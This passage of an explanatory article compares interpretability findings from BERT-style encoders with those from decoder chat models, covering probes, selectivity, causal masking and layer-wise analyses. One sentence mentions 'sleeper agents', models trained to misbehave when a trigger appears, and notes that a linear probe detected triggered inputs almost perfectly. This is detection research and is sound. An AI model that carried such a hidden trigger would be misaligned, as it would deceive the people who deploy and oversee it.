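# Which interpretability findings from BERT-style encoders hold in generative chat models

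## Encoder classifiers, chat models and how activations are probed

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. For language models, much of this research developed around BERT, a Google network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). Over the next four years, researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on BERT's internal vectors. They used the probes' scores to infer what such a network represents (parts of speech, sentence structure, which noun a pronoun refers to) and in which layers.

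Today's chat assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, like BERT. Unlike BERT, they process text in one direction only, generate it piece by piece, and have been trained further for conversation. Yet Li and Subramani (2025) observe in *Model Internal Sleuthing* that what we know about how language models encode linguistic information still comes mainly from early models like BERT and GPT-2. The question is how far those early results apply to chat models.

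### Tokens, layers and activations

A tokeniser cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. BERT base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, has 32 layers.

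Each layer does two jobs. Attention moves information between token positions, and a small feed-forward network (an MLP, or multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to the vector that is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this, leaving out a normalisation step, as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

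where $h_\ell$ stands for all the vectors after layer $\ell$. The running total is known as the residual stream. An activation, in the sense that matters for probing, is the vector for one token position at one layer. A ten-token sentence in BERT base therefore yields 120 activations, plus the ten input vectors.

Attention is the work of several attention heads per layer. A head turns the vector at each position $i$ into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares queries with keys to get weights, and outputs a weighted sum of values (a scaling constant is left out here):

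$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j)}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i^\top k_l)}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Attention weights are easy to inspect. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined all 144 attention heads in BERT base to see which words each one connects.

The sums in this formula also distinguish an encoder from a decoder. In an encoder such as BERT, they run over every token in the text, so a token can attend to tokens on both sides. In a decoder such as GPT or Llama, they stop at position $i$, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The two can otherwise be almost the same. Devlin and colleagues gave BERT base the same size as OpenAI's first GPT, and describe the two architectures as nearly identical apart from this attention mask.

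### From a sentence to a label

An encoder classifier is an encoder with a small output layer that assigns one of a fixed set of labels. For example, it might label the product review "The battery died after two days" as positive or negative. The tokeniser puts a classification token, usually written CLS, before the sentence and a separator token after it. In every layer, all positions exchange information in both directions, so the activation for "battery" can reflect the later word "died".

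The CLS token stands for no word. Its vector after the last layer, $C$, serves as a summary of the whole input, and the output layer turns it into label probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^\top)$$

Here $W$ has one row per label, and softmax converts the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With two labels and 768 numbers in $C$, the output layer has only 1,536 weights. The classifier can output only those two labels. If $p$ is 0.03 for positive and 0.97 for negative, it outputs "negative" and the computation ends.

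Developers make such a classifier by fine-tuning a pretrained encoder on labelled examples, adjusting the new output layer and all of the encoder's weights together. Devlin and colleagues warn that $C$ is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning.

### From a sentence to a reply

A chat model receives the same review inside a conversation. The user might type, "Is this review positive or negative? The battery died after two days." Software wraps the message in a chat template, which adds special tokens to mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn starts. The network processes these markers like any other token. Unlike in the encoder, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation for "battery" cannot reflect "died". The activation at the last position, just before the reply, can draw on the whole prompt.

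At that last position the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Rocchetti and Ferrara explain in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models* that the model applies a linear transformation to the final activation, followed by a softmax, and that the software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that ends the turn. The reply may be "Negative", or "That's a negative review, since the battery failed so quickly", or a question to the user. The output has no fixed place for the label, so a person or a program has to find it in the text.

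### How the two kinds of model are trained

BERT's main training objective is masked language modelling. Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens in each passage at random and trained the network to predict the original tokens from the context on both sides. They replaced 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask token and 10% with a random token, and left 10% unchanged. They did not mask every chosen token because mask tokens do not occur during fine-tuning. In a second, smaller task, BERT had to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text.

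Decoders train on next-token prediction. At every position the model outputs a distribution over the next token, and training raises the probability of the token that came next. This objective depends on the one-way mask, because with two-way attention each position could read the next token from the input.

Pretraining on next-token prediction produces a base model, which continues text and may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training turns it into a chat model. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same next-token objective to example dialogues in the chat template. Developers then usually optimise for preferences, raising the probability of replies that people or other models rated above the alternatives, or for rewards, such as a point for code that passes its tests. Fine-tuning an encoder classifier requires a new output layer, but the finished chat model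 needs none and still outputs a distribution over the next token. Developers often publish a base model alongside its post-trained version. Li and Subramani probed several such pairs to compare models that share an architecture but differ in post-training.

### The linear probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes probing in terms of two separately trained functions, the original model and a probe that maps the model's activations at some layer to a property such as part of speech. A researcher runs annotated sentences through the model, stores the activations from one layer, trains the probe on most of them and scores it on the rest. Repeating this for each layer shows where the property is easiest to recover. The model's weights stay frozen throughout. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, froze BERT so that its representations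 would not change to suit the probing task.

A common choice is a linear probe fitted by ridge regression, which Li and Subramani used on 25 models from BERT to Llama 3.1. Let $X$ hold $m$ training activations, one per row, each with $d$ numbers. Let $Y$ have one column for each of the $c$ possible labels, with a 1 for the correct label in each row and 0 elsewhere. The probe's weights are then

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

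where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights, which discourages the probe from fitting accidents of the training data. To label new activations $X_{\text{test}}$, the researcher computes $X_{\text{test}}W$ and takes the column with the highest score in each row. Each column of $W$ is a direction in activation space. For BERT base and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags, the whole probe has 768 × 45 = 34,560 weights. An MLP probe, which puts a non-linear layer in between, can also pick up properties that no single direction captures.

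A probe can score high even on a model that has learned nothing about language. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) reports a part-of-speech F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.5 for a probe on BERT base and 83.9 for a probe on the same architecture with random weights. Random activations still carry some information about which word is in each position, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

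### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can achieve by memorising words. A control task keeps the inputs and the set of labels but gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which it then carries in every sentence. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

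$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose a part-of-speech probe labels 950 of 1,000 test words correctly, or 95%. The researcher then gives each word an arbitrary tag, so that "battery" is always an adverb and "died" always a determiner, trains an identical probe on these tags and finds 800 correct, or 80%. The difference, 15 percentage points, is the probe's selectivity. Nothing about English links "battery" to adverbs, so the second probe must have recognised individual words and stored a tag for each. A probe with that much capacity could have reached much of its 95% on the real tags in the same way. The 15 points don't measure how much of the accuracy comes from grammar, because the two tasks are not equally hard. Selectivity is more useful for comparing probes. A probe that scored 94% on the real tags and 60% on the arbitrary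 ones would have a selectivity of 34 points, and would be better evidence about the activations although it is one point less accurate.

Hewitt and Liang found gaps of this size in ELMo, a recurrent network slightly older than BERT. For part of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. When the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, one MLP probe did slightly better on the arbitrary labels than on the real ones. The choice of measure could also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

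*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks do not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the ideal solver only memorises each word's label. The paper proposes comparing the information in the activations with the information left after applying a chosen function to them. Belinkov cites later work that found the two criteria almost equivalent. His own reservation is more relevant to chat models. Assigning each word a random label works for properties of words, but it is less clear how to build a control for properties of whole sentences. Much of what people want to know about a chat model concerns whole sentences, such as whether it represents a statement as true.

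*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early positions work more often than those from late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat that control.

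### What a probe result can support

Rocchetti and Ferrara use the sentence "The cat that chased the dog is sleeping", in which the verb must agree with "cat", not the nearer "dog". Suppose a probe on the activation just before the verb predicts correctly, nearly every time, whether the subject is singular. Researchers have taken results like this to support three claims of very different strength.

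The weakest claim is that the property can be decoded, meaning that some classifier can recover the subject's number from the activation. Accuracy on new sentences, compared with sensible baselines, is enough to show this. But Hewitt and Liang point out that if the activations preserve the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Decoding is still enough for some purposes, such as a warning system, which can be useful whether or not the model itself relies on the signal. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears, where a simple linear detector told triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

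A stronger claim is that the activations represent the property in a simple form, for instance with singular and plural subjects on opposite sides of a plane. A linear probe that succeeds with high selectivity is evidence for this claim, but it doesn't establish which property the probe has found. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that predicts grammatical category with 85% accuracy but may be relying on word identity, because so many words belong to only one category. To address this, they instead predict the activations from a list of features, remove one feature at a time, and measure how much worse the prediction gets.

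The claim most relevant to behaviour is that the model uses the property, for example that it makes "is" more probable than "are" because of the number information the probe found. A probe score cannot establish this, because the probe plays no part in producing the model's output. Belinkov describes experiments in which probes recovered a property from models whose training task did not require it. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations, by erasing the property or steering along its direction, and see whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, and say that probes alone do not justify claims about what a model uses.

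### The findings to be tested

Five results from the BERT years recur in the literature, and not all of them come from probes or from BERT alone. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the geometry of vectors in BERT, ELMo and one decoder, GPT-2. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning devised a structural probe to look for parse trees, which are diagrams showing which words in a sentence depend on which others. Merchant and colleagues later reused this probe. In the table, "semantic roles" means who did what to whom, and "coreference" means which expressions refer to the same thing.

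| Topic | Finding | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Order of layers | Part of speech is resolved in the lowest layers, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. | Tenney and colleagues |
| Trees as distances | After a linear transformation, squared distances between word vectors match distances in the parse tree. | Hewitt and Manning |
| Specialised attention heads | Single heads pick out particular grammatical relations, such as a verb and its direct object. | Clark and colleagues |
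| Geometry of the vectors | Vectors crowd into a narrow cone, and those for the same word differ more between contexts in higher layers. | Ethayarajh |
| Fine-tuning | Training for a task changes mostly the upper layers and leaves linguistic information decodable. | Merchant and colleagues |

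## What a token's activation can contain under two-way and one-way attention

Researchers who probed encoders often read the activation at the word being studied. *Improved Word Sense Disambiguation Using Pre-Trained Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) used BERT's vector for an ambiguous word to determine its meaning. *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) applied a classifier to the activations of ambiguous nouns in translation encoders and found plenty of information about their senses, even in the first layer. In a decoder, the activation at the same word may contain none of this information, because it cannot depend on later text.

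### The causal mask

Adding a mask term $M$ to the attention formula lets it describe both kinds of model. In a text of $n$ tokens, position $i$ gives position $j$ the weight

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j + M_{ij})}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp(q_i^\top k_l + M_{il})}$$

In an encoder every $M_{ij}$ is 0, so the term changes nothing. In a decoder, $M_{ij}$ is 0 when $j \le i$ and $-\infty$ when $j > i$. Since $\exp(-\infty) = 0$, every later token receives a weight of exactly zero, which is why a decoder's sums stop at position $i$. The decoder's version of $M$ is known as the causal mask. Adding layers does not get round it. The first layer's activation at position $i$ depends only on tokens 1 to $i$. The second layer combines first-layer activations from those same positions, so it brings in nothing from further right, and the same is true of every layer above. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost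 in the Prompt Order*, write this as

$$h_i = f_\theta(x_1, \ldots, x_i)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the function that the network computes. If two texts begin with the same $i$ tokens, a decoder's activations at those positions are identical, however differently the texts continue.

### A word explained by what follows it

Only the words after "bank" distinguish the riverbank in "The bank was steep and muddy" from the financial institution in "The bank was closed on Sunday". In an encoder, "bank" can attend to "steep" and "muddy" in the first sentence and to "closed" and "Sunday" in the second, so its activation can mark the sense from the first layer on. In a decoder, the activations at "The", "bank" and "was" are identical in both sentences. They can differ only from "steep" and "closed" onward.

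Suppose a researcher collects 500 sentences about river banks and 500 about financial banks, all starting with "The bank was", and trains a probe to tell the two senses apart from the activations at "bank". With an encoder's activations, the probe could in principle reach 100% accuracy, but with a decoder's it would receive the same vector for all 1,000 sentences and could do no better than 50%. That score would not show that the decoder fails to resolve the ambiguity, since it may do so a few tokens later.

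The limit concerns only what later text adds. In the notation of information theory,

$$I(h_i\,;\, x_{i+1}, \ldots, x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_i) = 0$$

which means that, for a given beginning, the activation carries no information about the continuation. In "The fisherman sat on the bank", the earlier words already point to a river, and a decoder can mark the sense at "bank".

When the cue comes before the ambiguous word, reading that word's activation works for decoders too. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tested Pythia, a family of decoders, on pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". They compared the distance between the two "lamb" activations with people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. In the best model, the distances explained about 60% of the variance in the ratings, close to the 64% that the researchers took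 as human-level. They excluded pairs with ambiguous verbs, as in "broke the promise", where the cue comes after the word, leaving 504 of the 672 pairs.

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) studies three decoders and assumes that the activation at an ambiguous word already reflects the relevant context. But its examples include "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". A decoder's activation at "bank" depends only on the words up to that point, which are the same in both sentences, so the two activations are identical and swapping them cannot change anything. The paper reports that after late-layer activations were swapped between sentences, about 95% of the model's top ten predictions matched the other sentence's. If pairs like this contributed to that result, the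 activations came from a later position than the one the paper names.

### Later tokens cannot revise earlier ones

One-way attention can affect a model's answers even though the last token can attend to the whole prompt. Ok and Lee gave 21 decoders multiple-choice reading comprehension problems, each with a passage, a question and four options, and varied only the order. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with the passage after the options, which was almost the same as with no passage.

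Failure to recall the options does not explain the accuracy gap. When asked to repeat them, the models did so correctly about 95% of the time when the passage came last, slightly more often than when it came first. Unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap, since five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The gap was nearly the same in base models (14.7 points) and their post-trained versions (14.1 points).

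Ok and Lee argue that when the passage comes last, the model computes the options' activations without using the passage. The final position can read those activations but cannot recompute them, so it has to match the passage and options all at once. Their interventions support this. Copying the options' activations from the passage-first prompt into the passage-last prompt raised accuracy by 6.0 points, and repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. Blocking attention from the options to the passage in the passage-first prompt lowered accuracy to 42.5%.

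For comparison, among models with two-way attention, the gap was 2.3 points for Flan-T5, which reads the prompt with an encoder, and close to zero for Dream, a 7-billion-parameter text diffusion model without a strict left-to-right mask. BERT and its relatives also had almost no gap, but this is weaker evidence because the paper likens their results to those of small models that answered nearly at random and so had little accuracy to lose.

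Writing out the reasoning helps because each generated token can attend to both the passage and the options. Step-by-step answers cut the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

### The last token or an average

To probe a property of a whole text, a researcher needs one vector for all of it. In BERT, this can be the activation of the CLS token, which comes first but attends to every token after it. In a decoder, the first token can attend only to itself, and only the last token can attend to the whole text. The usual alternative to using the last token's activation is mean pooling, which averages the activations at all positions. If each word in "The bank was steep and muddy" is one token, three of the six activations in a decoder's average come before "steep", the first evidence of which sense of "bank" is meant, so they can't reflect that evidence.

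Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks*, compared these options in Gemma 2, a Google decoder. They added an output layer, fine-tuned the model on GLUE, a set of English classification and similarity tasks, and varied both the mask and the pooling method. The average GLUE scores were:

| Attention during fine-tuning | Vector used | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
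|---|---|---|---|
| One-way | Mean of all tokens | 84.5 | 87.5 |
| One-way | Average with learned weights | 86.0 | 88.4 |
| One-way | Last token | 88.6 | 90.4 |
| Two-way | Best of several methods | 89.4 | 90.9 |

Averaging hurt mostly on one task, RTE, in which the model decides whether one text implies another. The 2B model scored 61.0 on RTE with the mean and 86.6 with the last token, which accounts for more than two thirds of the gap between the two methods' average scores. RTE has only 2,490 training examples. MNLI is the same kind of task with about 393,000, and the model scored 89.8 with the mean and 90.6 with the last token. With enough data, fine-tuning seems able to teach the model to work around the early positions. With two-way attention, the choice of vector made little difference. The 2B model scored 88.7 even with the first tokens, which are nearly useless under a causal mask.

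Probing leaves the model's weights frozen, so a probe does not benefit from fine-tuning. Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, scored vectors from an unmodified Mistral 7B chat model on part of MTEB, a benchmark for text vectors. The mean of the token vectors scored 45.9, against 32.5 for the last token's vector. The difference came from tasks that compare vectors by similarity, such as retrieval. On the classification tasks, where the benchmark trains a small classifier on the vectors much as a researcher trains a probe, both scored 58.2.

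The wording of the prompt also affects what the last token's activation contains. When Springer and colleagues instructed the model to summarise the text in one word, using a method from earlier work, the last token's classification score rose to 66.0 and its overall score to 55.0. This makes sense because the model uses that activation to predict the next token, and the instruction makes the next token depend on the meaning of the whole text. The last token can therefore serve as a summary, as CLS does in BERT, but it is a good one mainly when the prompt requires one. Devlin and colleagues gave a similar warning about the CLS vector, which is not a meaningful summary before fine-tuning.

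### Giving a decoder the right-hand context

Researchers already commonly used the last token's activation or an average over all tokens to represent a text. In 2024, two groups tried to remove the underlying limitation, that tokens can't attend to later ones. Springer and colleagues gave the model the text twice and averaged only over the second copy, where every token can attend to the whole first copy. They call the results echo embeddings. The Mistral model's overall score rose from 45.9 to 55.1. To check why, they used sentences that began identically but ended differently, and averaged only over the shared beginning in the second copy. The resulting vectors still tended to reflect how each sentence ended.

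In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2024) instead removed the mask by setting every $M_{ij}$ to 0. This alone usually hurt performance, because the models had never learned to use later tokens. On the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a linear probe's score for chunking (marking the words that form a phrase) fell from 88.2 to 78.2. The researchers then trained the model for 1,000 steps to predict hidden tokens from the context on both sides, and the score rose to 91.6. Removing the mask hurt Mistral 7B little, and the researchers suspect that its developers used some two-way attention in pretraining.

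These scores give a rough idea of how far a word-level probe copied from BERT underestimates a decoder. The gap was modest for chunking, at most 3.4 points, and some of that may be due to the extra training. A word and the text before it are usually enough to show which phrase the word belongs to. In the sentence about mud, however, the probe could not recover the sense of "bank" at all. The unmodified Llama model beat both BERT large (71.8) and a newer encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large (85.7), on chunking, though it is far larger than either.

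For whole texts, BehnamGhader and colleagues added a third step that trains the model to produce similar vectors from two slightly different passes over the same sentence. Mistral's average on the full MTEB benchmark rose from 42.5 with the causal mask to 49.4 after the first two steps and 56.8 after all three. BERT with the same kind of sentence training scored 45.5. However, the two kinds of model still differ after retraining. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) found that a 400-million-parameter encoder still beat a retrained 1-billion-parameter decoder on MNLI.

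Repetition also helps models answer questions. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that when Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models answered without reasoning first, repeating the whole prompt improved results in 47 of 70 tests and worsened none. With reasoning, the effect was neutral or slightly positive. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found no benefit from repeating only the question. The two results are compatible because, when only the question is repeated, the tokens of a passage still cannot attend to the text after them.

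### Positions in a chat prompt

A chat prompt has many more positions to probe than a single sentence does. Suppose a system instruction comes first, followed by the user's text, a question about that text, the template tokens that open the assistant's turn, and the reply. The activations in each part can depend only on that part and the parts before it.

| Position | What its activation can reflect | What to watch for |
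|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The instruction so far | It is identical whatever the user writes next. |
| User's text | The instruction and the text so far | It cannot depend on the question. |
| Question | The instruction, the text and the question so far | Early words of the question precede its point. |
| Template tokens before the reply | The whole prompt | The model may represent the coming answer more than the text. |
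| Generated tokens | The prompt and the reply so far | The answer may already be in the visible text. |

Template tokens are useful for probing because they are the same in every prompt. A probe cannot succeed on them by recognising the token, which is what Hewitt and Liang's control tasks are meant to detect, so differences between activations must come from the context. But post-training gives these tokens their role, and a base model may do little with them, which complicates comparisons between base and post-trained models at this position.

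Under one-way attention, the order of the prompt also matters. If the question "Is this review positive or negative?" comes before the review, the activations on the review tokens can reflect the task. If the question comes after the review, those activations are the same as they would be for a question about spelling. A sentiment probe on the review tokens then measures what the model computes without information from the question.

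Any claim about what a model represents therefore needs to specify the token position. "The model represents the sense of 'bank' in layer 10" is incomplete for a decoder, because it could be true at "muddy" and false at "bank" in the same sentence. A failed probe at one position does not show that the information is absent elsewhere. A successful probe at a late position can also mislead. If the model has already written "Negative", a probe on the next token may predict the model's verdict by detecting that word.

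## How the training objective decides what the layers keep

The attention mask determines which tokens an activation can depend on, while the training objective influences how much of that information is still easy to find at a given layer. When a decoder processes "The battery died after two days", its last-layer activation at "battery" is trained to predict the next token, "died". BERT's last-layer activation at the same position is trained to predict the token that belongs there, "battery". This applies even when the input has no mask token, because BERT is also trained to predict the original token at some positions where it is left visible or replaced with a random one. A probe on the last layer therefore receives vectors that serve different purposes in the two models.

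### One architecture, three objectives

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained small transformers on next-token prediction, masked language modelling and translation. The models shared the same architecture (six layers, vectors of 512 numbers), English training text and initial weights. The attention mask changed along with the objective, so the experiment measures their combined effect.

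To find out how much an activation reveals about its own token, they estimated mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The calculation needs discrete categories, but activations are continuous. They therefore took the 1,000 most frequent tokens, collected activations for 5 million occurrences of them, and sorted each layer's activations into 10,000 clusters of similar vectors. If $T$ is the token and $C$ the cluster its activation falls into, then

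$$I(T;C) = \sum_{t,c} p(t,c)\,\log_2 \frac{p(t,c)}{p(t)\,p(c)}$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, "is" and "was", and they are equally common. If each cluster contains only one of them, the cluster determines the token, and the mutual information between cluster and token is 1 bit. If half the clusters are 90% "is" and the other half are 90% "was", the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If every cluster contains equal numbers of both, it is zero.

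In the next-token model, information about the current token fell from layer to layer, while information about the next token grew. Information about the current token also fell in the translation encoder, but much less. In the masked model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call these two phases context encoding and token reconstruction.

The recovery is possible because attention lets a position draw information about its token from other positions. A layer cannot create information about the input that the layer below has lost, but that limit applies to all positions taken together. At positions where a random token had replaced the original, information about the replacement fell with depth and information about the original rose.

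Mutual information is hard to estimate from samples, so Voita and colleagues checked the result another way. For 100 words, they mixed activations of each word with activations of similar words, such as "are", "was" and "were" for "is", and counted how many of an activation's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. The resulting curves looked much like the mutual information curves. However, both methods depend on what dominates the vectors, so a linear probe may still find a token's identity along a minor direction after the clusters no longer separate that token from others.

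### Why the best layer for a probe moves

In a decoder's lower layers, the activation at a word mostly reflects that word and what came before it. Towards the top, it increasingly reflects what may come next. If the word is "battery", a probe for its part of speech may therefore do worse in the upper layers, while a probe for the next word's part of speech does better. Voita and colleagues saw this shift in supertags, detailed grammatical labels that specify what a word combines with on its left and right. In the next-token model, information about the left part of the label built up and then faded as information about the right part formed.

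In the masked model, information about neighbouring words peaked at the second of six layers. Supertags also became less prominent towards the top, where information about the word's own identity increased again. A property that depends mainly on the word itself may therefore be easy to read in BERT's last layers, while one that depends on context is easier to read lower down. A finding about one BERT layer does not carry over to the decoder layer with the same number, or even to the one at the same relative depth. This also makes it harder to compare the order in which linguistic properties appear.

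Larger decoders follow the six-layer pattern only partly. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to recover the current token from each layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, in both base and chat versions. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers and fell towards the middle, as in the small next-token model. It then partly recovered before falling again near the output. The final fall fits the account in which information about the next token displaces information about the current one, but the partial recovery does not. The two studies also used different measures, so model depth may not be the only reason their results differ.

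### Reading the middle layers through the vocabulary

Because a decoder's top layers prepare the next token, its activations can be read without training a probe. The logit lens takes the output matrix $W_U$, which normally turns the final activation into vocabulary scores, and applies it to an earlier one:

$$z_\ell = W_U^\top h_\ell$$

The highest-scoring tokens in $z_\ell$ are those whose directions are most aligned with the activation at layer $\ell$. At "two" in the battery sentence, a low layer might give nothing recognisable, a middle layer might give "hours", "weeks" and "days", and the last layer might give mostly "days".

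This can work because the residual stream is a running total, and only the total at the top has to match the next token. If $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the vectors that attention and the MLP add in layer $k$, then, leaving out normalisation,

$$W_U^\top h_\ell = W_U^\top h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(W_U^\top a_k + W_U^\top m_k\right)$$

The scores at a middle layer are a partial sum of the final scores. If several layers each contribute part of the prediction, this partial sum already gives likely next tokens high scores. In a masked model, the same projection at a visible token should give a high score to that token rather than the next one.

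In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) apply the logit lens to one component at a time. They credit the method to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist. When Qwen 2.5 7B had to complete a short story with a name from the story, one attention head near the top of the model aligned most strongly with "Dan". In an arithmetic task, an MLP near the top aligned with "3".

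The logit lens has no trained weights, so it cannot memorise labels as a powerful probe can. But training fits the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to the last layer only. An earlier layer may hold information in directions that later layers have yet to convert into vocabulary scores, and the lens would miss it. Kong and colleagues therefore treat the scores as diagnostic, not as calibrated predictions. Readable tokens suggest what a layer contributes, but their absence is weak evidence that the layer lacks information.

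### Middle layers and the drop in entropy

If the last layer is specialised for prediction, an earlier one may describe the text better. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 32 MTEB tasks, using each layer's activations in turn. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, BERT, and Mamba, a next-token model that uses recurrence instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The comparison somewhat favours intermediate layers, because it compares the best of many with only one last layer, but that alone is unlikely to produce gains near 16%.

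They also measured how widely the token activations within one text spread out. Let $Z$ hold these activations, one per row, and let $K = ZZ^\top$. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K$ show how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each main direction. The entropy of order $\alpha$ is

$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\left(\sum_{i}\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}(K)}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

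where $\mathrm{tr}(K)$ is the sum of the eigenvalues, so the fractions $p_i = \lambda_i/\mathrm{tr}(K)$ add up to 1. Skean and colleagues mostly take the limit as $\alpha$ approaches 1, which gives the familiar $S_1 = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$.

Suppose $K$ has just two non-zero eigenvalues. If they are 5 and 5, the fractions are 0.5 and 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69, using natural logarithms. If they are 9 and 1, the entropy drops to 0.33. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 2 in the first case and about 1.4 in the second.

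On Wikipedia text, the entropy of Pythia 410M dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the output, while in BERT base it stayed high and changed only mildly. The drop in Pythia deepened during training and was larger in bigger models. Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each element from those before it. Results from image models give this explanation some support. An autoregressive image model showed a similar drop and was most accurate in its middle layers, while two that learned by restoring masked patches kept improving up to the last layer.

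Other evidence suggests that the objective is an incomplete explanation. Mamba also predicts the next token, but its entropy curve was flatter than Pythia's. BERT and Pythia differ in size and training data as well as in objective. Low entropy also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has condensed the text. Since $K$ preserves the lengths of the vectors, one very large activation can dominate it. If one token's vector is 30 times as long as each of 99 others, it supplies about 90% of the total squared length, even if the others are as varied as before.

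### Word overlap near the drop

Rizwan and colleagues dispute that the middle of the drop is the best place to read meaning. They used sets of three sentences to test whether vectors reflect meaning or wording. For example, a set could contain "A black dog chases a white cat", the paraphrase "A white cat flees from a black dog", and the distractor "A white dog chases a black cat", which reuses the original's words but changes its meaning. A layer passes if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the vector for the distractor.

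With vectors averaged over all tokens, the success rate often dipped at about 40–60% of the depth, where entropy was lowest or had just begun to rise. Scores on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also tended to dip there, although reranking scores stayed flat and clustering scores generally rose with depth. The best layers were usually among the last few, but not always the last. Both studies therefore found the last layer unreliable, but they disagree about which layers are better, perhaps partly because they used different models.

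The overlap between the two dips does not show that low entropy causes the confusion, because Rizwan and colleagues found a similar dip in a model with two-way attention whose entropy stayed roughly constant. Post-training is not the source either, since base and chat versions had nearly the same success rates up to the middle layers, and the chat versions improved faster above that. Even models trained specifically to compare meanings still made errors caused by shared words, mainly when only an attribute or a relation changed.

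A middle layer could therefore be a poor default for comparing chat-model activations by distance. A trained probe is less affected because it can ignore the directions dominated by shared words. However, the Rizwan classification results also dipped around the same layers, even though they came from a trained classifier.

### Matched models compared by task scores

BERT and Llama differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the objective. The Ettin models, which Weller and colleagues built for this purpose, are pairs of an encoder and a decoder with the same data, architecture and training recipe, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Only the mask and the objective differ within a pair, although they still differ together. The researchers also gave the finished decoders two-way attention and trained them further to restore hidden tokens. The scores for the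 two largest sizes were:

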